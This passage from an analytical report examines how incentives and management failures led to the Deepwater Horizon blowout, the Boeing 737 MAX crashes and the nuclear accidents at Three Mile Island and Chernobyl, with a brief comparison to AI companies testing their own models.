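BP could still have found the bad cement with a cement bond log, which uses sound to examine the cement behind the pipe. A crew from the contractor Schlumberger was already on the rig to run one. It would have taken 10 to 12 hours and cost about $528,000 by Walz's figures, or under $200,000 by Schlumberger's. On a conference call on the morning of April 20, Guide asked whether they should run it. Nobody from BP, Halliburton or Transocean, which operated the rig, said yes, and BP sent the crew home.

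BP's plan called for a cement bond log only if fluid had leaked into the rock during the cement job, and none appeared to have. This reasonably suggested, but did not prove, that the cement was in the right place. Mark Hafle, BP's senior drilling engineer in Houston, told investigators that he had expected a "shittie" cement job. The court decided that BP had skipped the log mainly to save time and money, and that skipping it was a substantial cause of the disaster.

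### The misread pressure test

After the log, the one important check left was the negative pressure test. The crew replaces some of the mud with seawater, releases any pressure in the well and watches for pressure or flow. The cement is holding if the pressure stays at zero and nothing flows, but if pressure returns, something is leaking into the well.

To keep the mud and seawater apart, BP used a thick material left over from earlier attempts to plug cracks in the rock. BP would normally have had to ship the material ashore as hazardous waste, but believed it could dump it at sea once it had been through the well. None of the drilling experts at the trial had heard of anyone using it this way. The drilling-fluid contractor M-I had suggested this use but also warned BP that the material might plug narrow openings.

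The test began just before 5 p.m. When the drill pipe gave abnormal readings, Don Vidrine, BP's other manager on the rig, moved the test to a smaller pipe called the kill line. For 30 minutes nothing flowed from the kill line, probably because the leftover material had clogged it. The drill pipe, meanwhile, showed 1,400 psi. BP's managers and the Transocean crew declared the test a success, though experts on all sides later agreed that the pressure in the drill pipe meant it had failed.

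They attributed the pressure to a "bladder effect", but no witness had ever heard of that as a reason to pass such a test. When Kaluza emailed a detailed explanation of it five days later, BP's vice president for drilling in the Gulf replied with more than 500 question marks. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, also traced the accident to the decision to go ahead despite repeated signs that the cement had failed.

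BP had another chance that evening, when Vidrine and Hafle spoke by phone at 8:52 p.m. According to notes of a later interview with Hafle, Hafle told Vidrine that a properly arranged test can't show pressure on the drill pipe and none on the kill line. He suggested possible causes but accepted Vidrine's assurance that all was well, although he could have looked up the readings on his computer. When the call ended, the crew still had 36 minutes to close the well before oil and gas passed the blowout preventer. Instead, at 9:14, Vidrine ordered the crew to resume replacing mud with seawater. BP's accident report left out the call, and Barbier inferred that the company omitted it to avoid further blame.

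The agency problem explains little about this mistake. Vidrine, Kaluza and the Transocean crew were living on the rig above the well, and the crew members in the drilling cabin died in the explosion. That danger gave them a much stronger reason to be careful than any bonus or fine could. They seem to have wanted an explanation that would let them continue, and to have believed the one they found.

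The court called Vidrine and Hafle reckless, but the legal definition includes people who have all the facts and still don't grasp the danger. Fred Bartlit, the National Commission's chief counsel, said in November 2010 that his staff had not yet found anyone who consciously chose money over safety. Barbier later described three BP decisions as profit-driven: drilling the last 100 feet, skipping the log and using the leftover material. Both men could be right, because an engineer can try to save a day without consciously deciding to risk lives for it.

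### The missed signs and the blowout preventer

Oil and gas began to enter the well at about 8:52 p.m. Transocean's crew was mainly responsible for watching for this, with a Halliburton employee as backup. Between 9:01 and 9:08, the pressure rose slightly when it should have fallen. Barbier excused them for missing this because the change was subtle on a moving screen and obvious only in hindsight. He did not excuse them for the next few minutes, when the pressure rose by 246 psi with the pumps off.

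BP had made the well harder to monitor by allowing other work during this stage. For example, the crew pumped water straight from the sea, so nobody could compare the volume going into the well with the volume coming out. Nothing in the court's account suggests that anyone considered whether this convenience was worth losing the best warning of a kick.

At 9:31 the crew stopped the pumps to investigate another odd reading. Transocean's rule was to close the well before looking for the cause, but the crew left it open while they looked. They discovered the flow at about 9:41. By then it was too late to close the well below the gas, which had passed the blowout preventer at 9:38 or soon after. The crew then sent the flow to a device that separates small amounts of gas from mud, instead of sending it over the side of the rig. Gas spread across the deck and exploded at 9:49.

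The explosion cut the rig's connection to the blowout preventer. Losing that connection should have made the preventer's blades close automatically. Either of two separate control units could trigger the blades, but both failed. One had a dead battery, which Transocean had last changed in November 2007, despite its policy of changing batteries every year. The other had a wire connected backwards, which the standard test would have revealed.

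Transocean had warnings about the battery. In February 2010 its staff learned that batteries in a spare unit had run down in less than a year. A supervisor tried to check the one at Macondo but couldn't while the equipment was attached to the well. Five days later a more senior supervisor told a manager how old the battery was, and the court found no evidence that Transocean did anything more. A replacement would have cost very little, but reaching the battery would presumably have meant interrupting the work.

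Barbier thought working blades would probably have sealed the well that night. When a remotely operated vehicle triggered them two days later, the drill pipe had moved to one side, partly out of their reach. Some experts believed the pipe had already moved by the time of the explosion, in which case a good battery would not have helped.

### Counting slips and falls

BP and Transocean mostly measured personal safety, which means preventing everyday injuries such as slips and falls, rather than process safety, which means preventing rare major accidents such as blowouts. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, found that both companies focused too little on major hazards when they measured safety.

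Everyday injuries are common enough that a company can tell within a year or two whether it is getting better at preventing them, but blowouts are too rare for that. The *Deepwater Horizon* had successfully drilled about 50 wells before Macondo. By the 3/n rule, that record was still consistent with a 6 percent chance of disaster on each new well. A company can earn an excellent injury record by installing handrails and requiring gloves without learning whether its blowout preventer works.

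The Board suggested tracking more frequent events that bear on major accidents, such as the number of kicks, the crew's response to them, and inspections. Macondo would have looked bad on those measures well before April 20 because of the 33-minute delay in March and the neglected battery.

Transocean also paid its executives according to its flawed measures. In 2010 it scored itself zero on recordable injuries because of the deaths. But its score on a second measure, the "total potential severity rate", was still good enough for top managers to receive safety bonuses, according to EHS Today's *A Better Process Safety Management System Might Have Revealed Deepwater Horizon Deficiencies*. The Los Angeles Times reported that federal regulators had also given both companies safety prizes over the years.

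In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people. In January 2007, three years before the blowout, a panel led by James Baker, a former secretary of state, told BP that it had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence of process safety. The Chemical Safety Board's report that year recommended wider use of process safety indicators, according to Process Engineering's *BP 'slipped and tripped' to Macondo disaster* (2012). When the Board compared the Texas City explosion with the Deepwater Horizon blowout, it found what EHS Today called "eerie" similarities.

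A blowout preventer had already stopped a similar accident on one of Transocean's North Sea rigs, but the company did not fully pass on the findings to crews elsewhere. In Dillon's terms, this was a resilient near miss because the last defense had worked.

The court judged BP's safety management less harshly than the Board did. It found that BP had a process safety system that covered Macondo, and that nobody had proved the system was defective or a cause of the blowout. But a company can have a sound safety system on paper and not notice that its staff aren't using it. Barbier was also deciding legal responsibility for one accident, while the Board was looking for weaknesses that might cause another.

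### Did the $75 million cap make BP careless?

The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 capped an offshore well operator's liability for spill damage, such as fishermen's lost income, at $75 million. This looks like Shavell's judgment-proof problem, except that the law, rather than the firm's assets, limits what the firm pays.

But the cap did not apply to the cost of cleaning up the oil or to fines under the Clean Water Act, which could reach $1,100 for every barrel spilled and about four times as much for gross negligence. It also did not apply if gross negligence or a breach of federal safety rules caused the spill. BP waived the cap, and Barbier found that the company had broken several federal rules.

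The bond log shows how little difference the cap should have made. Skipping it saved BP about $1 million, including half a day of rig time. If a blowout would have cost BP only $75 million, skipping the log was worthwhile as long as it raised the chance of a blowout by less than 1 in 75. At the actual cost of $65 billion, the added risk had to be below 1 in 65,000. BP could not have foreseen the full bill, but even a $10 billion loss would put the limit at 1 in 10,000. It is hard to believe the added risk was that small, because BP considered Macondo one of its five or so riskiest deepwater wells and its senior engineer expected bad cement.

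By this calculation, self-interest alone should have led BP to run the log. The messages quoted in the court's findings are about fragile rock, stuck pipe and lost time, and nobody in them compares the cost of a precaution with the cost of a blowout, with or without a cap. The cap may still matter for smaller drillers, which can't pay for a large spill, and some regulators make such companies post bonds in advance.

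Transocean tried to use a different limit. An old shipping law sometimes lets a shipowner limit its liability to the ship's value after the accident, which is very little if the ship has sunk. Barbier refused to apply the limit because Transocean's managers knew or should have known about problems such as poor training and neglected maintenance.

### Three companies and one well

BP designed the well and made the final decisions. Transocean supplied the rig and its crew, while Halliburton supplied the cement and a worker to help watch for oil or gas entering the well. Each company could believe that another was guarding against a blowout.

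Under Halliburton's contract, for example, BP was to treat the company's cement recommendations "as opinions only", and BP's own rules called reliance on a contractor's expertise "unacceptable". BP was therefore formally responsible for checking the mixture, but Gagliano did not warn BP about his test results, and BP did not wait for better ones.

BP's managers and Transocean's crew may also have relied on each other's judgment of the pressure test. The crew had the authority to stop work, but a senior crew member testified that "it was BP's well" and that BP's manager had the final say. If BP's managers accepted the "bladder effect" explanation from a Transocean worker, as they later told investigators, they were relying on a crew with less training and information than BP's engineers. Once BP had accepted the test, the crew probably thought the well was sealed and so had less reason to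 take odd readings seriously.

Even while the rig was burning, it was unclear who was in charge. The captain could have cut the rig loose from the well by pressing at most two buttons, but he believed he needed permission from Transocean's drilling manager. The company had told him in a letter that he was in charge during an emergency, but that well control operations were not an emergency.

The contracts also shifted some of the cost of mistakes to BP, which had agreed to cover certain claims against Transocean and Halliburton. The court upheld those promises. The arrangement created some moral hazard, although Transocean still lost its rig and several of its workers.

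The National Commission concluded that the root cause was a failure of management at all three companies, according to *Several immediate causes contributed to Macondo blowout* (Moritis, 2011). Barbier assigned 67 percent of the fault to BP, 30 percent to Transocean and 3 percent to Halliburton. He also thought BP's conduct deserved punitive damages, which courts add to punish a wrongdoer. But under the rule in his region, a company owes them only if the misconduct came from its policies or a policy-making official. Vidrine and Hafle did not make policy, so BP did not have to pay them.

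## The Boeing 737 MAX crashes

On October 29, 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people aboard. On March 10, 2019, another 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. On both flights, a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

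LeCun expects companies to stop once they realize that something isn't safe, and few disasters test that expectation as directly as the 737 MAX crashes. For the 19 weeks between the crashes, both Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aircraft makers, knew what MCAS could do. BP, by contrast, found out how dangerous its well was when it exploded.

The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and its Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But much of its evidence is Boeing's own emails and documents. Many of its criticisms also appear in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight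 Control System* (2019), which was written by experts from nine foreign aviation authorities, NASA and the FAA itself.

### Why Boeing refitted an old airplane

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, whose new engines were expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15 percent. Its main competitor was the Boeing 737, a design from the 1960s. In January 2011 James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's commercial airplane business, told employees that he didn't expect to put new engines on the 737. He thought Boeing should probably build a completely new airplane toward the end of the decade.

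American Airlines had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than ten years. In the spring of 2011, its chief executive told Boeing's chief executive that he was about to order hundreds of jets from Airbus. Boeing dropped its plan for a new airplane, and by the end of August it had launched the 737 MAX with commitments for 496 aircraft. One industry analyst estimated that a 737 with new engines would cost Boeing about $3 billion to develop, compared with about $10 billion for a new design.

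Boeing could have afforded the extra $7 billion, since it spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares between 2013 and 2019. But it could not have made American Airlines wait until the end of the decade, and this is the pressure from rivals that the economists' models describe. Refitting the 737 was not in itself dangerous, and Boeing had already done it successfully several times.

### What simulator training would have cost

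Airlines wanted their 737 pilots to fly the MAX with little retraining. If the FAA judged the new model similar enough to the old one, pilots would need only a short computer course. Otherwise they would need flight simulator sessions, which are expensive, and some airlines had too few simulators.

In December 2011 Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on every MAX if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order and options on another 191, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and almost $400 million. The credit-rating agency Moody's later estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, so the discount would have taken about 7 to 8 percent of that.

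Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective". In 2013 Boeing managers rejected an additional way of checking airspeed, partly because of its cost and because it might have led to simulator training. A year later Boeing announced that pilots wouldn't need simulator training, two years before the FAA made its decision. The FAA eventually accepted a course that it expected to take about two hours.

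Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, also tried to dissuade airlines from voluntarily giving their pilots simulator training. In December 2017 he wrote to a colleague, "I save this company a sick amount of $$$$."

### How MCAS worked

The MAX's engines were too big for the space under the 737's low wings, so Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. In some conditions this made the nose tend to rise too far. If a wing meets the oncoming air at too steep an angle, called the angle of attack, it stalls, which means that it loses lift. MCAS, short for Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, was supposed to counter this tendency:

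1. A sensor on the side of the airplane measures the angle of attack.
2. If the angle is too steep while a pilot is flying by hand with the wing flaps up, MCAS moves the horizontal stabilizer, a small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.
3. The pilot can move the stabilizer back with a switch, but if the sensor still shows a steep angle, MCAS acts again.
4. To stop it altogether, the pilot has to flip two other switches that cut the power to the stabilizer's motor.

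The airplane had a sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one of them at a time. When Lion Air's sensor gave a reading about 21 degrees too high, MCAS responded as if the airplane were stalling, although it was flying normally. Software that compared the two sensors could have detected the disagreement without any new hardware.

Boeing originally designed MCAS for sharp turns at high speed, which passenger jets rarely make. In March 2016 Teal and his boss, Keith Leverkuhn, approved a redesign so that it would also work at low speeds, where it had to move the stabilizer farther. The Joint Authorities Technical Review said this changed MCAS "from a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system". It found that Boeing had not consistently updated its safety assessments to reflect the change. Boeing later told the FAA that it had not repeated its analysis of what would happen if parts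 of the system failed.

Hours after the redesign won approval, Forkner asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. Prosecutors later charged Forkner with deceiving the FAA, but a jury acquitted him in 2022.

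Boeing thought pilots didn't need to know about MCAS because they already trained for a stabilizer that moves when it shouldn't, and the remedy was to flip the same two switches whatever the cause. This made the airplane's safety depend on how quickly a surprised pilot would recognize the problem, which federal guidance assumed would take four seconds.

### Warnings inside Boeing

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found several occasions before the Lion Air crash when someone at Boeing noticed a problem.

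| Date | Warning | What Boeing did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic" | Repeated the finding in at least six internal documents, with no record of sending them to the FAA |
| December 2015 | An employee asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS | Kept the single sensor |
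| June 2016 | After a test flight, an employee raised concerns about faulty sensor readings and about MCAS working against the pilot | Made no adequate change after colleagues discounted the concerns |
| August 2017 | Boeing found that an alert for disagreement between the sensors didn't work on most MAX aircraft | Scheduled a fix for 2020 and did not tell airlines |
| June 2018 | Ed Pierson, a factory supervisor, wrote that production pressure was harming quality and that "all my internal warning bells are going off" | Continued to speed up production |

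After the 2016 test flight, another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague replied, "I don't think this is safety", except that a pilot could fight MCAS and over time end up with the stabilizer badly out of position. That is roughly what happened in both crashes. The colleague foresaw this kind of accident but did not consider it a safety issue, presumably because he assumed the pilot would flip the switches in time. Normalization of deviance explains this less well than it explains NASA's damaged seals, because MCAS had not yet misfired on a passenger flight.

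Teal told the committee that when he approved the redesign he didn't know that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had needed more than 10 seconds. He said he had relied on the program's engineers, none of whom reported to him. If his account is right, the person with the authority to stop the redesign lacked facts that might have led him to do so. Boeing had given him restricted stock after the MAX's first flight in 2016 to thank him for keeping to the schedule.

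### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

US law lets the FAA delegate parts of its certification work to the companies it regulates. Boeing paid employees called Authorized Representatives to check designs on the agency's behalf. AI companies likewise do much of the testing of their own models.

Most aviation authorities delegate in this way, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that even extensive delegation does not have to compromise safety if the regulator stays closely involved. The FAA did not stay closely involved. Its office for overseeing Boeing had too few specialists, some of whom had little experience with key parts of the design, and it knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently.

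The two employees who raised concerns about MCAS in 2015 and 2016 were Authorized Representatives. The delegation system had therefore put people where they could see the problem, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that the 2016 concerns never reached the FAA. At least four representatives also knew about the 10-second test and did not report it. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39 percent of the representatives who responded said they had felt "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

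At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing employees decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes, if Boeing emphasized MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact." An Authorized Representative agreed with the plan.

Boeing and the FAA had already received one warning about these arrangements. In January 2013, regulators around the world grounded another new Boeing jet, the 787, after two battery fires, neither of them fatal. US investigators found that Boeing had made flawed safety assumptions, FAA oversight had been weak, and Authorized Representatives had missed critical problems.

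Much of what Boeing did with the MAX was within the rules. It was not required to report the 10-second test, and a draft FAA review in February 2019 found no violations in how Boeing had certified MCAS. Christopher Hart, who chaired the international review, wrote that as aircraft grow more complex, "compliance with every applicable regulation and standard does not necessarily ensure safety." A ban on unsafe aircraft is of limited use if the regulator learns about a danger only when the manufacturer chooses to report it.

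### Nineteen weeks between the crashes

Within days of the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA knew that a bad sensor could make the stabilizer push the nose down. On November 6, 2018, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin that told pilots how to respond, and the FAA made the instructions mandatory the next day. Neither the bulletin nor the FAA's order named the software, MCAS. The FAA had named it in a draft but deleted the reference. Boeing described MCAS to airlines on November 10, after some had asked.

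In December the FAA estimated that if nobody fixed MCAS, there would be about 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet, with more than 2,900 deaths. The estimate assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, according to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019). That was equivalent to one crash every two or three years, according to Fox Business' *Boeing 737 allowed to fly after first deadly crash despite FAA concerns*.

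Boeing responded to the danger by starting work on new software, but it kept building and delivering the MAX. At the end of January it told the FAA that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of the manual were still valid. It also asked the FAA to require only the lowest level of training on the new software, a level pilots could complete by reading. On March 1, nine days before the Ethiopian Airlines jet crashed, the FAA replied that this might not be enough and that Boeing was "proceeding at risk".

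After the Lion Air crash, Boeing saw the threat and worked on a remedy, but the MAX kept flying until governments grounded it after the Ethiopian crash. China, the European Union and Canada did so before the FAA, which grounded it on March 13.

### Why the aircraft kept flying

Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA after the crashes, defended its decision at a hearing in December 2019. Aerospace America reported that the agency had believed its emergency instructions to pilots were enough. Boeing said the FAA had agreed that these measures "sufficed to allow continued operation" until the new software was ready, according to TravelPulse's *Document Shows FAA Predicted More Fatal Boeing 737 MAX Crashes*.

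This was less reckless than the forecast of 15 crashes suggests, because the forecast covered several decades without a fix, and Boeing expected to have a fix much sooner. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would mean one per 9,600 aircraft-years. About 300 MAX aircraft were in service during the 19 weeks between the crashes, which comes to roughly 110 aircraft-years. Based on the FAA's forecast, the chance of another crash in that time was only about 1 percent.

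Grounding the fleet would have been expensive. American Airlines later lost an estimated $50,000 a day on each grounded MAX. At that rate, 300 aircraft would have lost about $2 billion in 19 weeks, and airlines would have expected Boeing to compensate them. The crashes and the grounding had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion by January 2020. If a second crash would cost Boeing that much, then under the G/L rule it should have grounded the MAX only if the chance of a second crash was above roughly 10 percent. If the chance was 1 percent, a company that cared only about its own losses would have kept the planes flying.

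But 1 percent was hard to reconcile with the MAX's record. When the Lion Air jet crashed, the MAX had been carrying passengers for 17 months and fewer than 250 were in service, so the whole fleet had flown for at most 350 aircraft-years. One crash in 350 aircraft-years implies about a 27 percent chance of another within the next 110. A single crash is very weak evidence for a rate, and the new instructions to pilots should have reduced the danger. Still, the estimate would have had to fall by well over half before it was in Boeing's interest to carry on.

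These figures are rough, and nobody has shown that Boeing made such a calculation. But Boeing and the FAA already had the explanation for the first crash, and they still appear to have thought a second was unlikely before the fix.

The FAA's long safety record may have made this easier to believe. FAA's *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019), testimony to Congress two months after the Ethiopian crash, pointed out that US airlines had had one passenger death in ten years and more than 90 million flights. Nearly all of those flights were on other aircraft, so they provided almost no evidence about MCAS.

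The estimate also seems to have had little influence inside the agency. In December 2019 Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee he wasn't familiar with the estimate's details. An expert panel of the National Academies later made 13 recommendations for improving the FAA's method, but the agency declined to discuss the 2018 estimate with the panel, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

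### Did the pilots and mechanics cause the crashes?

Some of Boeing's defenders blamed the airlines. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation agency, does describe serious failures at Lion Air. The faulty sensor was a used part that a mechanic had installed the day before the crash. MCAS activated on the next flight. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit noticed that the airplane was diving, the captain cut the power to the stabilizer, and the crew flew on to Jakarta.

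That flight was a near miss that could have prevented the crash, but the captain did not write in the maintenance log that the stabilizer had misbehaved or that he had used the switches. The mechanics in Jakarta worked on a different problem and returned the jet to service. South China Morning Post's *Indonesia's Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX* (2019) adds that Lion Air should have grounded the jet after its earlier faults, and that 31 pages were missing from the jet's maintenance logs.

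On the next morning's flight, the captain repeatedly countered MCAS by moving the stabilizer back. He then handed control to his first officer, who did not move it back far enough, and the jet dived. The first officer had struggled with aircraft handling in training, and he had needed about four minutes to find a checklist whose first steps he should have known by heart. During the flight, an air traffic controller also gave the crew eight heading changes.

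Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) summarizes the Indonesian finding as nine contributing factors, with Boeing as the catalyst and the other factors also necessary for the disaster. However, Boeing's decisions led to some of the airline's mistakes. If the alert for disagreeing sensors had worked, the crew would probably have reported it and the mechanics would have found the bad sensor. If the manual had described MCAS, the captain of the earlier flight might have known what to write down.

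The Ethiopian jet had no known technical problems before its last flight. Its pilots had access to the FAA's instructions, and they did cut electrical power to the stabilizer. But they had left the engines at takeoff thrust, and the plane was going too fast for them to turn the stabilizer by hand. When they restored the electrical power, MCAS pushed the nose down again. US investigators later complained that Ethiopia's final report didn't adequately cover the crew's performance.

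Better pilots might have saved both flights, but the MAX crashed twice in five months at two airlines on different continents, and Boeing sold it to airlines of every standard. A manufacturer that wants to avoid disaster has to allow for confused pilots and for mechanics who miss things, because it can't choose who will be on duty when a sensor fails. Boeing eventually accepted much of this. It changed MCAS to use both sensors and to stop activating repeatedly, and in January 2020 it recommended the simulator training it had spent years avoiding.

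### The criminal case and the door plug

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA, but agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing paid $2.5 billion and reformed its compliance program. Most of the money was compensation for airlines.

In January 2024, two days before the three years were up, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. The panel, called a door plug, fills the space for an exit that the airline doesn't use. Nobody died, but more than a dozen lawsuits followed, according to Law360's *Boeing 737 Max Door Plug Suits Get Special Discovery Judge*. Investigators found that workers had removed the panel for a repair and put it back without the four bolts that should have held it. They did this at the factory in Renton, Washington, that Pierson had warned about in 2018.

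Greenspan expected a bad loss to make banks exceptionally cautious for a while. Boeing lost billions of dollars over the MAX, yet five years after the first crash it let one leave the factory without the bolts that secure a door plug. The company had redesigned MCAS thoroughly under a 20-month FAA review, so it learned about the specific danger behind the crashes, but it seems to have learned much less about problems in how it built airplanes.

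The Justice Department decided in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. In 2025 the department chose not to prosecute in return for further payments. The judge disagreed with the department's request to drop the case but granted it that November, according to Wicho's *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio* (2025).

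One of those payments was a $444.5 million fund for the estates of the 346 people who died, or about $1.3 million each. The fund was about to start paying out in September 2026, as Ryan reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* (2026). One jury awarded far more, $29 million, to the family of a UN engineer killed on the Ethiopian flight, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*. If every family had won that much, Boeing would have owed about $10 billion, but most settled.

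### How much did Boeing have to fear?

Boeing survived the crashes and the grounding. Its shares cost $383 three weeks before the Lion Air crash and $440 on March 1, 2019, so investors seem to have treated that crash as a passing problem. In December 2019, after the MAX had been grounded for almost nine months, the price was $355, only 7 percent lower than before either crash. The price fell steeply in 2020, when the pandemic sharply reduced air travel.

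Investors had good reasons to expect Boeing to survive. Airlines that wanted to switch could go only to Airbus, which had a waiting list of several years, and Boeing is one of the US government's main suppliers of military aircraft. Boeing's managers may have expected the company to survive for the same reasons. If they did, Boeing resembles a bank that expects a bailout, and its case is weaker evidence about how a firm behaves when a mistake would destroy it.

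But Boeing had reason for caution even if it didn't fear bankruptcy. The most it could have owed Southwest was about $400 million, roughly 2 percent of what the crashes had cost it by January 2020. Even if avoiding simulator training was worth several times that in extra sales, it was a bad bargain for shareholders unless the added risk of disaster was very small. The 10-second test had given Boeing reason to doubt that the risk was that small six years before the Lion Air crash.

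## Nuclear accidents and the industry's policing of itself

Boeing could expect to survive its crashes because airlines had almost nowhere else to buy large jets. Nuclear operators have less protection, since coal, gas and wind also make electricity, and an accident at another company's plant can ruin them too. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, recounts how the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan pushed Germany to give up nuclear power and halted a revival many had expected in the United States.

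A nuclear operator has a selfish reason to care about safety at every plant, including those it doesn't own. This did not prevent the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Before each accident, someone had identified an important weakness, but nobody with the power to correct it did so in time. After Three Mile Island, however, US companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and its record is some of the best evidence that fear of ruin can make an industry careful.

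### The stuck valve at Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost much of its cooling water through a relief valve. The valve had opened to release excess pressure but then failed to close. A light in the control room showed only that the controls had sent a signal to close it, and the operators took this to mean it had closed.

The operators also misread the water level. Their gauge measured the water in a tank connected to the reactor, and that level rose even as the reactor was losing water. Afraid of overfilling the system, they cut the flow from the emergency pumps from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The leak continued for more than two hours, and the fuel overheated. If they had left the pumps alone, the fuel would have survived even with the valve stuck open, according to the *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident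 At Three Mile Island*. President Carter had appointed the commission, chaired by Dartmouth College president John Kemeny, two weeks after the accident.

Almost the same thing had happened 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor also made by Babcock & Wilcox. In September 1977 a relief valve there stuck open, the level in the tank rose while the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the emergency pumps. The reactor was running at only 9 percent power, and the leak ended after about 20 minutes when a backup valve closed, so the incident did no serious harm.

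Some engineers at Babcock & Wilcox saw how lucky Davis-Besse had been. In November 1977 one of them, Joe Kelly, suggested in a memo that the company should tell its customers. According to Jack Devanney, a writer who advocates nuclear power, a colleague replied sarcastically that the operators had done the right thing, since everything had come out fine. In Dillon's terms, the colleague treated the event as a resilient near miss, while Kelly thought it was a vulnerable one. Bert Dunn, who headed the company's work on emergency cooling, sent a stronger memo in February 1978. According to one internal memo, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the same event at full power would have uncovered the fuel.

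The Kemeny Commission found that a senior engineer's warning "fell between the cracks" 13 months before the Three Mile Island accident, and that heeding it could have prevented the accident. Relief valves had already stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants, and the company had not told its customers. An engineer at another utility sent the company a similar analysis in April 1978 and waited nine months for an answer. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates US nuclear plants, raised the problem in January 1978, but the NRC didn't alert the utilities either.

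A warning might not have reached the operators even if someone had sent it. At Three Mile Island, analysts without a nuclear background screened the reports from other plants and could take months to pass them on. The training department held one two-hour class a year on other plants' experience. A valve had also stuck open at the same reactor a year before the accident, and the utility responded by installing the misleading light.

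Normalization of deviance also played a part. The utility's rules required operators to close the backup valve if the pipe behind the relief valve got hotter than 130°F. The pipe had been well above that for weeks, but the backup valve was still open. One supervisor testified that he had never seen fewer than 52 alarms lit in the control room.

A written estimate of the risk existed before the accident at Three Mile Island, though disaster myopia is most likely where there is none. A government-sponsored study in 1974 had concluded that small leaks were much more likely than the large pipe breaks that regulators concentrated on. By the time of the accident, US reactors had run for a combined total of more than 400 years, and the Kemeny Commission thought, based on the study's figures, that such an accident "should have been expected" in that time. The NRC had not used the study systematically.

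The reactor building contained almost all of the dangerous radioactive material. The commission estimated that the accident would cost between $1 billion and $1.86 billion if the reactor could be repaired, but the reactor never ran again.

### Chernobyl, where there were no shareholders

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on April 26, 1986, was a type called the RBMK. Two flaws in its design contributed to the explosion. The first was that boiling could increase the reactor's power. The water in an RBMK cools the fuel but also absorbs neutrons, the particles that keep the nuclear reaction going. When the water turns to steam, it absorbs fewer neutrons, so the power can rise, which makes more steam.

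The second flaw was in the control rods, which operators lower into the reactor to slow the reaction. Each rod had a neutron-absorbing section with a length of graphite hanging below it. When an operator pulled a rod all the way out, the graphite sat in the middle of the reactor with 1.25 meters of water beneath it. When the rod came back down, the graphite displaced that water. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so an emergency shutdown could at first speed up the reaction in the lower part of the reactor. The rods took 18 seconds to go in fully.

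Soviet engineers had discovered the rod problem in late 1983, when they started up Chernobyl's fourth reactor and another at Ignalina in Lithuania. The chief designer told the other RBMK plants about it, promised changes, and proposed that operators should never fully withdraw more than 150 of the rods. The changes were never made and the limit was never imposed. Many people believed that the flaw would matter only in conditions that could never arise, according to *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

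The first measurements may have made the problem look minor. A letter translated by Forgotten Chernobyl describes an effect at Ignalina equal to about 3 percent of what would make a reactor's power run away almost instantly. But that figure came from lowering only 24 emergency rods. Chernobyl's fourth reactor had 211 rods, and the operators had withdrawn almost all of them on the night of the accident.

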